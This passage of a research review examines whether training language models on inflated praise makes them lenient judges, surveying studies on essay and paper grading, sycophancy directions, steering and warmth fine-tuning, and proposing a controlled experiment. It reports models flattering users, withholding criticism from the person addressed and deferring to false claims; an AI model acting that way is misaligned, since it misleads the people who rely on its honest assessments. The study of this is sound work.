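The researchers call an evaluation sycophantic if the score is at least 70, the explanation confirms less than 30% of the details in the description (with more weight on distinctive ones), and the explanation doesn't largely copy the description. Between 6.0% and 22.3% of evaluations met this definition, depending on the model.

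The researchers compared each score with the model's own explanation and had no trusted score for the portrait, so they didn't measure leniency directly. A model that correctly gave a portrait 90 but explained the score only briefly would count as sycophantic. The test also differs from one for feedback sycophancy, since no user had expressed an opinion about the portraits. Two experts reviewed 10,000 of the classifications and mostly agreed with each other, but they saw only the description, score and explanation. Without the image, they couldn't tell whether the score was too high.

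The lack of low scores is stronger evidence of leniency. Shah and colleagues counted how often a model gave a score of 40 or less while pointing out details that were missing or wrong. Qwen2-VL did this in 0.01% of evaluations and LFM2-VL in 0.09%, while MiniCPM-V-4.5 did it in 22.6%. Nobody had filtered the portraits for quality, so it is unlikely that so few deserved criticism. Qwen2-VL's scores averaged 82.8 with a standard deviation of only 5.8, so they can do little to separate good matches from bad ones.

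Sycophantic evaluations were more common in smaller models, but a trend across six models from different developers could have many causes.

### Reviews of research papers

Language models also tend to be generous when they review research papers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compares model and human ratings of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. Human reviewers gave 168 of the papers an average of 6.0. The models gave an 8 to 95 of these, a 6 to 47, a 5 to 24 and a 3 to two, for an average of about 7.

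The text of the reviews can also be generous. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) searched ICLR reviews for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution". Such phrases appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by Llama, 21 of 50 by Qwen and 16 of 50 by GPT, compared with 44 of 192 by people. Nobody had asked the models to recommend acceptance or rejection. The models differ a lot, and GPT's rate of 32% is not far above the human rate of 23%.

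Model ratings in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* were closer to human ratings for papers that people had rated highly. Part of this could be a statistical effect, because human reviews are noisy. Papers with very high average ratings tend to have been lucky with their reviewers, and another group of human reviewers would probably rate them lower.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) uses one human review of each paper to sort the papers by quality, then compares the model reviews with the remaining human reviews. Reviews written entirely by models had substantially higher scores than the human reviews at every level of quality, so these judges were too lenient overall. Their scores also barely rose as the papers got better, which means they were poor at telling strong papers from weak ones.

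A judge that is lenient on average can still be unfairly harsh on particular kinds of work. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers repeatedly gave low scores to some papers that human reviewers had rated at about 5 out of 10, and one of these papers had been accepted at ICLR.

The choice of reference also affects the result. Reviewers at a selective conference know that most submissions will be rejected, which may keep their scores down. A model without this information could rate papers higher for that reason alone.

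### Essay graders that mark too low

Most of the evidence on student essays suggests that language models grade more harshly than humans, rather than more leniently. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, had ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and Llama mark American school essays and found that both generally gave lower scores than the human graders. ChatGPT was the harsher of the two. Human graders tended to reward longer essays with more linking words, regardless of spelling and grammar. The models detected spelling and grammar mistakes and seemed to take marks off for them.

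A 2026 follow-up by Mathew, Taher, Kundu and Barbosa likewise reports that models penalise small errors that people discount. The two studies share authors, so they are not fully independent.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) report a larger replication in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*. They tested five open models on nearly 40,000 essays from three collections, with two prompts each. The mean signed error was negative in all 30 combinations of model, collection and prompt, ranging from −0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B on a collection scored from 1 to 6 to −1.57 for GPT-OSS 120B on one scored from 1 to 5. The models were especially harsh on grammar and writing conventions.

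More detailed instructions in the prompt had different effects on different sets of essays. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the full scoring guide instead of just the scale, its error on essays with a single overall score shrank from −0.39 to −0.05. On a collection with separate scores for content, organisation and language, the full guide made the model harsher, and its error grew from −0.19 to −0.34.

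Newer models show the same tendency. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on seven sets of work that people had rated on graded scales. All three gave lower scores than the human raters on six of the sets. On essays by English learners, people gave one of the top two levels in 36.3% of cases, while no model did so in more than 4.2%.

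The six sets also included dialogues and replies written by AI assistants. The assistant replies matter most here, because a judge scores such replies when it supplies reward for training. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the models' instructions left out, but they did not test this.

Their results also show how much a judge's measured leniency can depend on the human reference scores. They tested two classifiers that choose from a fixed set of answers without writing anything, and one of these, Perplexity's Decider, was much closer to the human raters on the learner essays. Two people had rated each essay, and almost half of their average scores fell halfway between two levels. The Decider looked harsh when the researchers rounded these averages up, with a mean signed error of −0.46, but the same Decider scores had an error of +0.004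 when they rounded the averages down.

Not every study finds harsh marking. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that models scored Estonian exam essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters, and within the range of human scores. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes the findings on agreement as mixed. These results, and especially the 219-point spread that Sunkavalli found, are reasons not to assume that any particular model will mark essays too low.

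### Scores that crowd into the middle

Some judges avoid both ends of the scale. In *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024), GPT-4 marked 60 master's-level essays and used a narrower range of grades than the human graders. Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in *MAGIC*, where Gemma 3 12B scored 48 sample essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Its scores for qualities such as organisation and grammar stayed near the middle, while the human scores covered the whole range. The researchers also noticed some grade inflation.

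This squeezing of scores, known as score compression, can make the same judge look lenient in one test and harsh in another. Imagine a judge that scores from 1 to 10 according to the rule *s = 3 + 0.4q*, where *q* is the score that the work deserves:

| Deserved score | Judge's score | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | +1.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 6.2 | −1.8 |

This judge is lenient on a batch of weak essays and harsh on a batch of strong ones. On a batch that averages 5, its mean signed error is zero because it overrates the weak essays and underrates the strong ones by the same total amount. Its rank agreement is perfect on all three batches.

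A tester can detect compression by comparing the standard deviation of the judge's scores with that of the reference scores, as Kucia and colleagues do. Reporting the signed error separately for weak, average and strong work also helps. If the concern is flattery, the figure for weak work is the most important.

### Leniency and flattery

A judge may be lenient because it misses faults, even if it never learned to flatter. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish judgment errors, where a judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess the work, from judgment biases, where something irrelevant to quality sways it. A judge that accepts a confident explanation of why the square root of 36 is 7 might be unable to spot the mistake, or might be swayed by the confident tone.

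To measure bias, Zhou and colleagues start with comparisons that the judge gets right, add an irrelevant feature such as a more confident tone to the worse response, and see whether the judge changes its verdict. A tester could similarly take bad work that a judge has correctly rejected and add a note saying that the author is proud of it. If the judge then accepts the work, it is not just missing the fault. Like the cue-varying test on comments, this test would miss a judge that overrates everyone's work.

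Models may be lenient because they miss faults, which would explain much of the evidence. They are lenient about code advice and research papers, where faults can be hard to find, and harsh about spelling and grammar, where faults are easy to find. This doesn't obviously explain why models also give dialogues low marks, and none of these studies was designed to test the explanation. But a general habit of flattery would not easily explain the harsh essay marks.

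Some indirect evidence also suggests that a model can overpraise without marking leniently. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excess praise in comments from GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Rao and Callison-Burch found that later models from the same two developers, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, mostly gave lower marks than human raters did. The model versions and tasks differ between the studies, so this is only a hint.

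Inflated praise in the training data may have made a judge more lenient even if its marks are still too low. For example, a model that marks essays half a point too low might have marked them a full point too low without that praise.

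## Why praise training might spread to grading, and why it might not

In feedback data, the model is always talking to the person who wrote the work. It could fit the examples by learning to praise work generously in general, or only when talking to its author. The examples don't favour either rule, and the two lead to different behaviour only when the model grades work for somebody else.

Which rule a model learns probably depends on the rest of its training and on how it already represents praise, quality and its users.

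### Three routes from praise to lenient grades

Training a model to imitate thousands of gushing comments might shift a general trait, making the model more agreeable in everything it does, including grading. It would then give higher scores to nearly all work and point out fewer faults in its written criticism. Most of its pairwise choices would stay the same, because both scores would rise together, but it might start to favour responses that are themselves agreeable. A general shift would also change the model's behaviour outside evaluation. For example, it would give in more often when a user disputes a correct answer.

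Training might instead teach the model that mediocre work is good. Models learn what words mean from how people use them, and a model that often sees "excellent" applied to mediocre essays could learn a lower standard of excellence. It would then overrate mediocre essays even in private and have trouble choosing between a mediocre essay and a good one. Its written criticism would suffer most, since it might miss a weak argument or list it as a strength. Asking it to be strict would not help much. The damage might be limited to the kinds of work that the training data overpraised, so a model trained on flattering comments about essays might still grade code properly.

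The most superficial way praise training could spread to grading is through word choice. Training on inflated praise makes positive words, and perhaps high numbers such as "9/10", more likely to follow a piece of work. Many judges write their reasons before giving a score, and once a judge has called an essay "strong", a high score is likely to follow. The judge might still list the right faults, but in kind language and with a score that doesn't match them. This habit would hardly affect a choice between options (A) and (B), because neither letter is a term of praise. A tester could detect a habit of writing high numbers by reversing the scale. If 1 is the best mark and 10 the worst, a judge with this habit would look harsh, while a judge with a lower standard would still be lenient.

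### Kindness to the person addressed

On the opposing account, praise training changes only how the model talks to authors. It still assesses a student's essay as a 5, but it has learned to respond to the student as if the essay deserved an 8. When the author is absent, the model's scores, pairwise choices and written criticism should be as good or as bad as they were before the training. The overpraise should return when the prompt reveals that the person asking for the grade wrote the essay.

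The table applies each account to two essays, using invented scores out of 10 from a judge that was accurate before training:

| What training changed | Essay that deserves 5 | Essay that deserves 7 | Choice between them | Criticism of the weaker essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general trait | 7 | 9 | Correct | Mild, with some faults left out |
| The standard for good work | 8 | 8 | Close to a coin toss | Misses faults, even on request |
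| Positive words and high numbers | 7 | 9 | Correct | Lists the faults in kind language |
| Manners towards the author | 5 | 7 | Correct | Complete |

A model could also combine these changes. It might be slightly lenient in private and much more lenient when addressing the author, so a gap between the two scores does not prove that the private score is free of leniency.

### Persona vectors and the general trait

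Research on persona vectors makes the general-trait route concrete. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated a way to find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers can measure how far activations lie along that direction, as Yang and colleagues did with training data, or use it to steer the model.

Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, could explain how narrow training has wide effects. Training a model to imitate inflated praise might shift its activations along the sycophancy direction on every prompt, including grading prompts. A developer could check for this by running the same grading prompts through the model before and after training and comparing its activations along that direction.

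A sycophancy direction seems to exist long before assistant training begins. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a sycophancy vector taken from a checkpoint about 0.2% of the way through pretraining. Adding this vector to the fully pretrained model raised the sycophancy score a judge gave it by 4.71 points. Feedback data would therefore only have to strengthen a trait that was already there.

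Other results suggest there may be no single sycophancy trait for praise training to strengthen. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that examples of sycophancy from different datasets fell into two clusters in small Llama models. Detectors that worked well within one cluster did poorly on the other.

The role a model takes on may also matter. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with directions for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that were not derived from examples of sycophancy. Selected critical roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built direction did in Gemma, and 98% as much in Qwen. If a grading prompt puts a model into a similar state, it could offset some of the model's sycophancy, though a prompt may not have the same effect as steering.

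### Praise and agreement inside the model

A general trait should affect flattery and agreement together. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two share a mechanism, using arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple statements. In a typical example, a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, and the response either accepts or corrects the claim. They added flattery such as "You are brilliant" to some responses, both accepting and correcting. They analysed agreement only on questions that the model reliably answered correctly when no user had made a claim, so that accepting a false claim would indicate deference rather than ignorance.

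They studied three behaviours: praise, agreement with false claims and agreement with true claims. For each, they recorded the activations *h* at the end of the response and subtracted one average from another:

*w = mean h with the behaviour − mean h without it*

They calculated *w* at every layer for each of the nine datasets, then extracted the direction the datasets had most in common. They compared pairs of behaviours using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

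In Qwen3 30B, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered in later layers. The cosine between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

Nearly perpendicular directions do not prove that two behaviours have separate causes, a caution that *Playing Devil's Advocate* also gives about its own directions. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore steered three of the models by adding a multiple of each direction to the activations:

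*h′ = h + αw*

The number *α* sets the strength. If praise and agreement depended on the same mechanism, steering for praise should change both. The table gives the average size of the change across layers, in percentage points:

| Model | Change in praise | Largest change in either kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.75 | 7.89 |

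Steering for agreement with false claims was similarly selective in Qwen3 30B, changing that behaviour by 16.63 points and the others by about 1 point at most. Steering was less selective in Llama, where steering for praise changed agreement with false claims by almost 8 points. On a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3 30B agreed with false claims 49.8% of the time without steering and 50.0% with praise steering in either direction.

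Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain why a single sycophancy vector can work even if sycophancy is several distinct behaviors. A direction calculated from a mixture of flattery and agreement overlaps with the directions for both, so adding it changes both. Successful steering with a persona vector is therefore weak evidence for a single underlying trait.

These results count against the general-trait route and fit the idea that a model can be kind without losing its judgment, for example by calling a user brilliant while still correcting their arithmetic. But the study doesn't involve grading work. The answers are simple facts that the model knows, and the praise is for the user rather than their work. To measure praise under steering, the researchers had the model complete "you are ..." and classified the adjective it chose.

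Praise for an essay is harder to separate from judgment than praise for its author, because "this is an excellent essay" is both a compliment and an assessment of its quality. It's also more relevant to grading, since a grader assesses the work and not its author.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran an experiment that comes closer to feedback on work. They identified 1,000 weights that supported deference to users' mistaken answers in each of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and set those weights to zero. On new questions, the share of correct answers that a user's remark could overturn fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen.

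The models' comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems did not become less positive overall. Llama's average positivity score rose from 49.4 to 49.9, and Qwen's from 42.2 to 47.9. If one trait caused both behaviours, weakening it should have reduced both. But the test could have missed a modest effect because it was probably small. The percentages are consistent with samples of 74 solutions, 22 arguments and 28 poems.

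### Verdicts on a third person and replies to a user

If models are kind only to the person they address, they should be more critical of the same person when writing about them to somebody else. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, using seven models and 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one condition, they asked each model to evaluate "the narrator's actions", using five wordings of the prompt and taking the majority verdict. In the other, they gave the model the same post as a message from the user, with no further instruction. GPT-4.1 labelled whether each response implied that the narrator had acted wrongly, and its labels mostly matched those of three human annotators.

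When the models criticised the unnamed narrator, they often withheld the same criticism from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 27.7% of the cases where it had found fault, and Llama 3.3 70B in 46.3%. The reverse was rare. Llama criticised the user after clearing the narrator in 4.0% of cases, or one post out of 25.

This favours the addressee account. The models could still identify bad conduct when they wrote about a stranger, so they had not simply learned to regard it as acceptable.

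However, only the third-person prompt asked for an evaluation. A model given just the post might have offered sympathy or advice because it wasn't asked for a verdict, and that reply would be labeled as finding no fault. A fairer comparison would have the user ask for an evaluation too.

The missing request is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues also tested 400 posts that expressed unpopular opinions, with a separate label for replies that took no position. Llama changed 39.5% of its mixed verdicts into full agreement when it replied to the user, so it often endorsed the opinion rather than just avoiding the subject. GPT-4o did this only 9.6% of the time.

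The models also withheld criticism of the user's conduct more often when a system prompt mentioned the user's mood. The average increase was 12.9 percentage points when the user had been feeling lonely and 7.8 points when the user was joyful. The post was the same with and without the mood, and there was no explicit request in either case, so neither factor can account for the increase.

These results don't show that the private verdicts were right. In third-person evaluations of the same 200 posts, Qwen2.5 7B found fault with the narrator in 58% and Claude in 94%, so they cannot both be well calibrated, even with no user to flatter. A model that was lenient in general and even more lenient towards users would also show the gap that Li and colleagues measured. Their posts concern conduct and opinions, and a model may judge the quality of essays or programs differently.

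### Steering the sense of an addressee

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, manipulated how strongly a model treats text as addressed to someone. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, to find features that respond to signs of an addressee: chat formatting, an instruction to converse instead of continuing a text, and first-person wording such as "I think". They then strengthened or weakened these features in both the pretrained and assistant versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

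In the assistants, strengthening these features generally increased sycophancy and weakening them reduced it. Of 60 comparisons for each assistant, 58 in Gemma and 54 in Llama were statistically significant and in the expected direction. In the pretrained models, none of 32 comparisons in Gemma and only four of 32 in Llama met both criteria. The feature for conversational instructions had the strongest effect. Strengthening it raised Llama's score for validating users in personal conflicts from 0.50 to 0.62, and weakening it lowered the score to 0.25.

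This also favours the addressee account, since the models flattered less when they had a weaker signal that they were addressing someone. The results were less clear when the models had to choose between two verdicts on a personal conflict. Strengthening the signal made the Llama assistant excuse the user 36.75 percentage points more often, but it also made the pretrained Llama do so 19.75 points more often. Assistant training may therefore have strengthened an existing connection between the signal and excusing the user.

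Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained Gemma models with the name "John" in place of the usual "user" label. The sycophancy the models learned towards John extended about equally to five other names.

A grading request usually arrives in the same chat format as any other message, which complicates the case for honest grading. The model is still addressing someone, even if that person is a developer who did not write the essay. To score honestly, it has to distinguish the author from other people who might ask about the work. Li and colleagues' results suggest that models can do this to some extent, because their third-person prompts also came from a user and the models still responded with criticism.

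### When the author's opinion stays in the prompt

If the addressee account is right, a model should defer less to the user when it knows the user will never see its answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 answer multiple-choice questions after a user endorsed a wrong option. The prompt specified whether the user or only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's claim swayed the models about equally in both conditions, and separate checks indicated that the models understood who would receive the answer.

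Shapira and colleagues argue that models treat claims in a prompt as evidence and give a user's unsupported opinion too much weight. The same false claims had more influence when the prompt attributed them to sources that seemed credible, such as experts or textbooks. If they are right, a model can defer to a user without any tendency to seek approval.

The design could have hidden some effect of the audience, because the prompt always told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness. The questions were also factual, and the experiment with deleted weights suggests that deference on facts and positive feedback have partly different causes. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that weakening the feature for conversational instructions halved Llama's validation score but reduced the rate at which it abandoned correct answers only from 72.1% to 67.0%.

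Hiding the author's opinion of the work from a judge may matter more than keeping the score from the author. If an essay comes with a note calling it the student's best work, the judge could treat the note as evidence of quality, even when the prompt makes clear that the student will never see the score.

### Evidence on standards and wording

There is only indirect evidence on whether praise training lowers a model's standards or just makes positive words and high numbers more likely. Shapira and colleagues found that a system prompt warning against sycophancy reduced the positivity score of Llama's comments from 49.4 to 25.3. A different prompt reduced Qwen's from 42.2 to 21.4. If training had lowered the models' standards, a short instruction should not have changed their comments so much. But the scores measure only how positive the comments were, and a model told to be tough can criticise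 good work too. The lower scores therefore do not show that the models had already detected the real faults without the prompts.

Shah and colleagues found that some vision-language models give scores that their written reasons don't support, as the wording route predicts, but nothing connects this pattern to praise in the models' training data. The low essay marks that Rao and Callison-Burch found are also hard to reconcile with a strong general habit of writing high numbers.

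## Testing whether praise training changes the grader

The most direct test is to train a model on inflated praise and then have it grade work whose author is absent. Researchers need several copies of one model for this, because different models vary too much in leniency. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that judges averaged 96.5% accuracy across 60 combinations of model and prompt, but on one group of difficult items their leniency rates ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If a flattering model were more lenient than a blunt one from another company, the difference could have many causes besides the praise training.

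### Four copies of one model

Suppose a researcher has 3,000 student essays with trusted scores, and an assistant whose weights are public. For each essay, they prepare three comments addressed to the student:

- **Inflated praise.** A mediocre essay is "excellent", with one small suggestion for the ending.
- **Accurate and neutral.** The essay is average, and its second paragraph doesn't support its main claim.
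- **Accurate and warm.** The student chose a good topic and the opening works well, but the essay is average for now because the second paragraph doesn't support its main claim.

The researcher fine-tunes one copy of the assistant on each set, using the same essays and settings, and leaves a fourth copy untrained.

The same writer, human or model, should produce all three sets. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how a teacher model can pass undesirable behaviours, including sycophantic agreement, to the model it helps train through preference data that isn't about those behaviours. If a flattering model wrote the accurate comments, some of its habits might reach the copies meant to be free of them.

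All four copies then assess new essays in two settings, using the same 10-point scale so that the scores can be compared. In the feedback setting, the user says they wrote the essay and asks for comments and a score. In the blind setting, the copy receives the same essay in a new conversation, with an ordinary grading prompt and no mention of the author. The researcher can also measure the praise in the comments with SyPr, from Vennemeyer and colleagues, to check that the first copy learned to overpraise.

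The test should include a kind of work absent from the training data, such as computer programs. If the grader is lenient only about essays, that would suggest it learned a lower standard for essays rather than a general trait or a habit of writing high numbers.

### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio measures how much of the extra generosity towards authors carries over to blind grading:

*transfer ratio = rise in blind scores / rise in feedback scores*

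Each rise is the average score from the copy trained on inflated praise minus the average from a control copy, on the same works. The table gives invented results for essays that deserve 5.0 on average:

| Copy | Score given to the author | Blind score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Accurate and neutral | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Accurate and warm | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Inflated praise | 6.9 | 5.6 |

The inflated copy scores essays 1.8 points higher than the accurate and warm copy when addressing the author, and 0.6 points higher when grading blind. A third of the added generosity therefore carries over to blind grading.

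A ratio of 0 would mean that the training changed only how the model treats authors, while a ratio of 1 would mean that the model had become just as generous to everyone. The ratio doesn't measure how much damage the training did. If both scores rose by 0.1 points, the ratio would be 1, but hardly anyone would notice the difference. The 0.6 is more important to someone who wants to use the model as a grader.

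The ratio is also unreliable when the feedback scores barely change. Suppose the researcher tests 300 essays, and the difference between two copies' scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across essays. Each average rise then has a margin of error of about 0.17 points, and the ratio in the example has a margin of about 0.10. If the feedback scores had risen by 0.3 and the blind scores by 0.1, the ratio would still be 0.33, but its margin would be about 0.6.

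These margins allow for the choice of essays but not for chance differences between training runs. Two copies trained on the same comments in a different random order can grade slightly differently, so the researcher should repeat each kind of training several times.

### What the comparisons rule out

Comparing the untrained copy with the one trained on accurate, neutral comments shows the effect of fine-tuning on honest comments. In the example, it makes the grader stricter and lowers its blind score from 5.5 to 5.0. A researcher with only the untrained copy for comparison would find that inflated praise raised feedback scores by 1.1 points and blind scores by 0.1. The ratio would be 0.09, and the researcher would miss most of the transfer.

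Training on accurate examples can change a grader a great deal. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), after light fine-tuning on about 3,900 graded exam answers, five small models agreed with a pair of human graders at least as closely as a human grader did. Those models were trained directly on grading, so training on comments addressed to students may have a weaker effect.

Inflated praise is usually friendly as well as wrong, and either quality could make the grader lenient. The copy trained on warm but accurate feedback tests the effect of tone alone. If this copy also gave high blind scores, the developer would have to change the tone of the training data as well as correct its verdicts.

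The untrained copy must be the exact version from which the other copies started. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an intermediate stage of training reduced the rate at which SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers to 24.5%, and SFT then more than doubled it. The rate was still lower than after pretraining, so comparing the SFT model with the pretrained one would wrongly suggest that SFT helped.

The experiment is safer with model weights that the researcher can store. Sunkavalli lost access to one commercial model partway through a study when its provider restricted it. He also found that averaging repeated calls makes a judge's score more stable but not more accurate, so extra calls can't replace a stored copy of the model.

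Fine-tuning can also damage a grader in ways that look like leniency. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) compared models' fact-checking verdicts before and after assistant training. They discarded any model that seldom answered in the required format, couldn't separate true claims from false ones, or ignored a poster's record of false claims. Five of the 11 models failed one of these checks, and these failures had produced effects that looked plausible. In the praise experiment, every copy should at least score clearly good essays higher than clearly bad ones.

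AlDahoul and Zaki also found that training changed how models reacted to irrelevant details, such as an emoji showing the poster's favourite colour. Some of these changes were as large as the effect they were studying. A researcher could add a meaningless detail to the grading prompt, measure how much training changes the model's reaction to it, and treat shifts of that size as noise.

### Training models to be warm

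No published study appears to have trained a model on inflated praise and then tested its blind grading. The available evidence comes from experiments that each address part of the causal claim, by changing a model's tone, steering its activations, giving it a persona in the prompt, or tracking its verdicts through training.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) ran the best-known training experiment, which concerns warmth. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, they fine-tuned models on 1,617 chat conversations whose replies had been rewritten in a warmer style. They report that the warmer models were less accurate on factual and medical questions and more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026.

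In the study, training on friendly conversation affected answers to factual questions, which supports the idea that training on one kind of task can change behavior on another. But the study measured accuracy and sycophancy, not grading. The training also changed the style of the replies without deliberately adding inflated praise for users' work.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that warmth was not the main cause of the lost accuracy. They rebuilt the dataset with more conversations, 15,870 in total, and trained three versions of each model. The no-tone version learned from the original replies, the warm version from replies rewritten to be warm throughout, and the adaptive version from replies whose tone suited the subject. This is the closest published design to the praise experiment.

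The table gives the percentage of correct answers on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge:

| Test | Model | Untrained | No tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 65 | 65 | 68 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3 8B | 82 | 73 | 76 | 75 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 73 | 70 | 71 | 71 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 64 | 60 | 59 |
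| TriviaQA | Qwen3 8B | 54 | 49 | 45 | 49 |
| TriviaQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 49 | 35 | 44 | 37 |

The warm and no-tone versions of Llama both scored nine points lower on TruthfulQA than the untrained version, so the warm rewriting can't explain the loss. Without the no-tone version for comparison, the loss would have looked like an effect of warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the training conversations, which run over several turns, and the tests, which mostly consist of single questions.

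The results don't entirely rule out harm from warmth. On TriviaQA, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 each did four points worse than the no-tone versions, while the warm version of DeepSeek-R1 did nine points better. The original replies came from ChatGPT and may already have been fairly friendly, which would make the contrast in tone smaller than the labels suggest.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives more reason for concern. They trained models on 4,803 examples closer to the test questions, with either a warm tone throughout or a tone chosen for each subject. MASK, one of the tests, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it expresses at other times. Uniform warmth lowered the honesty score from 50% to 27% in Llama, from 31% to 22% in Qwen3 and from 68% to 55% in DeepSeek-R1. The models trained with a varied tone scored 42%, 51% and 62%, respectively.

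A model that contradicts its own beliefs under pressure resembles one that privately rates an essay at 5 and tells the student it deserves an 8. If this comparison holds, warm training damaged what the models said more than what they believed, and a blind grade might be unaffected. The experiment can't settle this because its varied-tone data also included firm replies written to resist sycophancy, and it lacked a no-tone version for comparison.

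Their sycophancy test can't settle the question either. The untrained models chose the non-sycophantic answer only 3.7% to 6.4% of the time, so there was little room for training to make them more sycophantic.

### Steering a grader

In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) used persona vectors to change a model's character and measured the grades it gave. The vectors covered seven pairs of opposite traits: evil and good, apathetic and empathetic, hallucinating and factual, humorous and serious, impolite and polite, optimistic and pessimistic, and sycophantic and candid.

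Wu and Henriksson steered three models, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, in both directions along each vector. Counting the unsteered version, each model had 15 settings. In each setting, the model first answered ten school questions in science and English language arts, taken from a public set for American pupils aged roughly 13 to 16. This produced 1,500 simulated student answers per model. They pooled all 4,500 answers and had every model grade the whole pool in all 15 settings, for about 202,500 grades, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

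The table gives each model's average grade without steering and the largest shifts in either direction:

| Model | Average grade, unsteered | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.760 | +0.029 (towards good) | −0.028 (towards impolite) |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.709 | +0.023 (towards optimistic) | −0.030 (towards humorous) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.525 | +0.233 (towards good) | −0.101 (towards factual) |

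On a question worth three marks, a shift of 0.029 is less than a tenth of a mark, and a shift of 0.233 is about 0.7 of a mark. So steering barely affected the two Qwen models on average, while one setting made gpt-oss-20b a much more generous grader.

The shifts tended to match the trait. Graders steered towards evil or impoliteness were harsher, and graders steered towards goodness or optimism were more lenient. The shifts were similar across the three models but far from identical, with pairwise correlations of 0.50 to 0.57.

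Sycophancy was not the most lenient setting in any of the three models, and candour was not the harshest. Steering towards sycophancy therefore raised grades by no more than 0.029 in Qwen3 4B and 0.023 in Qwen3 32B. The upper bound for gpt-oss-20b is much looser, at 0.233. Wu and Henriksson don't include sycophancy among the traits that follow the general pattern. If flattery and lenient grading came from the same trait, the sycophancy vector should have been among the strongest, and a vector for goodness should not have had a stronger effect in two models.

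The vector may have been the wrong one for this test. Wu and Henriksson derived it from instructions to agree with people's opinions and tell them what they want to hear. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models represent agreement and praise along nearly separate directions, so a vector for praising people's work might have had a larger effect on grades.

Steering changed grades 2.5 to 3 times as much on language arts as on science. In Qwen3 4B, grades under the most lenient and harshest settings differed by 0.338 on an essay about censorship but only 0.021 on a question about cell membranes. A grader whose average shifts by 0.03 can therefore still be unreliable on essays, which have no fixed list of correct points to limit the grader's judgment.

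Steering can also make a grader lenient by damaging it. Steering gpt-oss-20b towards hallucination raised the grades it gave by 0.142, and Wu and Henriksson suggest that a grader that is less accurate about facts may miss faults. The steered models also often wrote worse answers, with invented evidence and contradictions. Some of the leniency may therefore come from impaired judgment rather than a shift towards kindness.

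The difference between the models is also hard to interpret. Wu and Henriksson multiplied every vector by the same number without first making the vectors equally long, so the push may have been stronger in gpt-oss-20b. They attribute the difference to that model's architecture, which activates only part of the network for each word, but they tested just one model of that kind.

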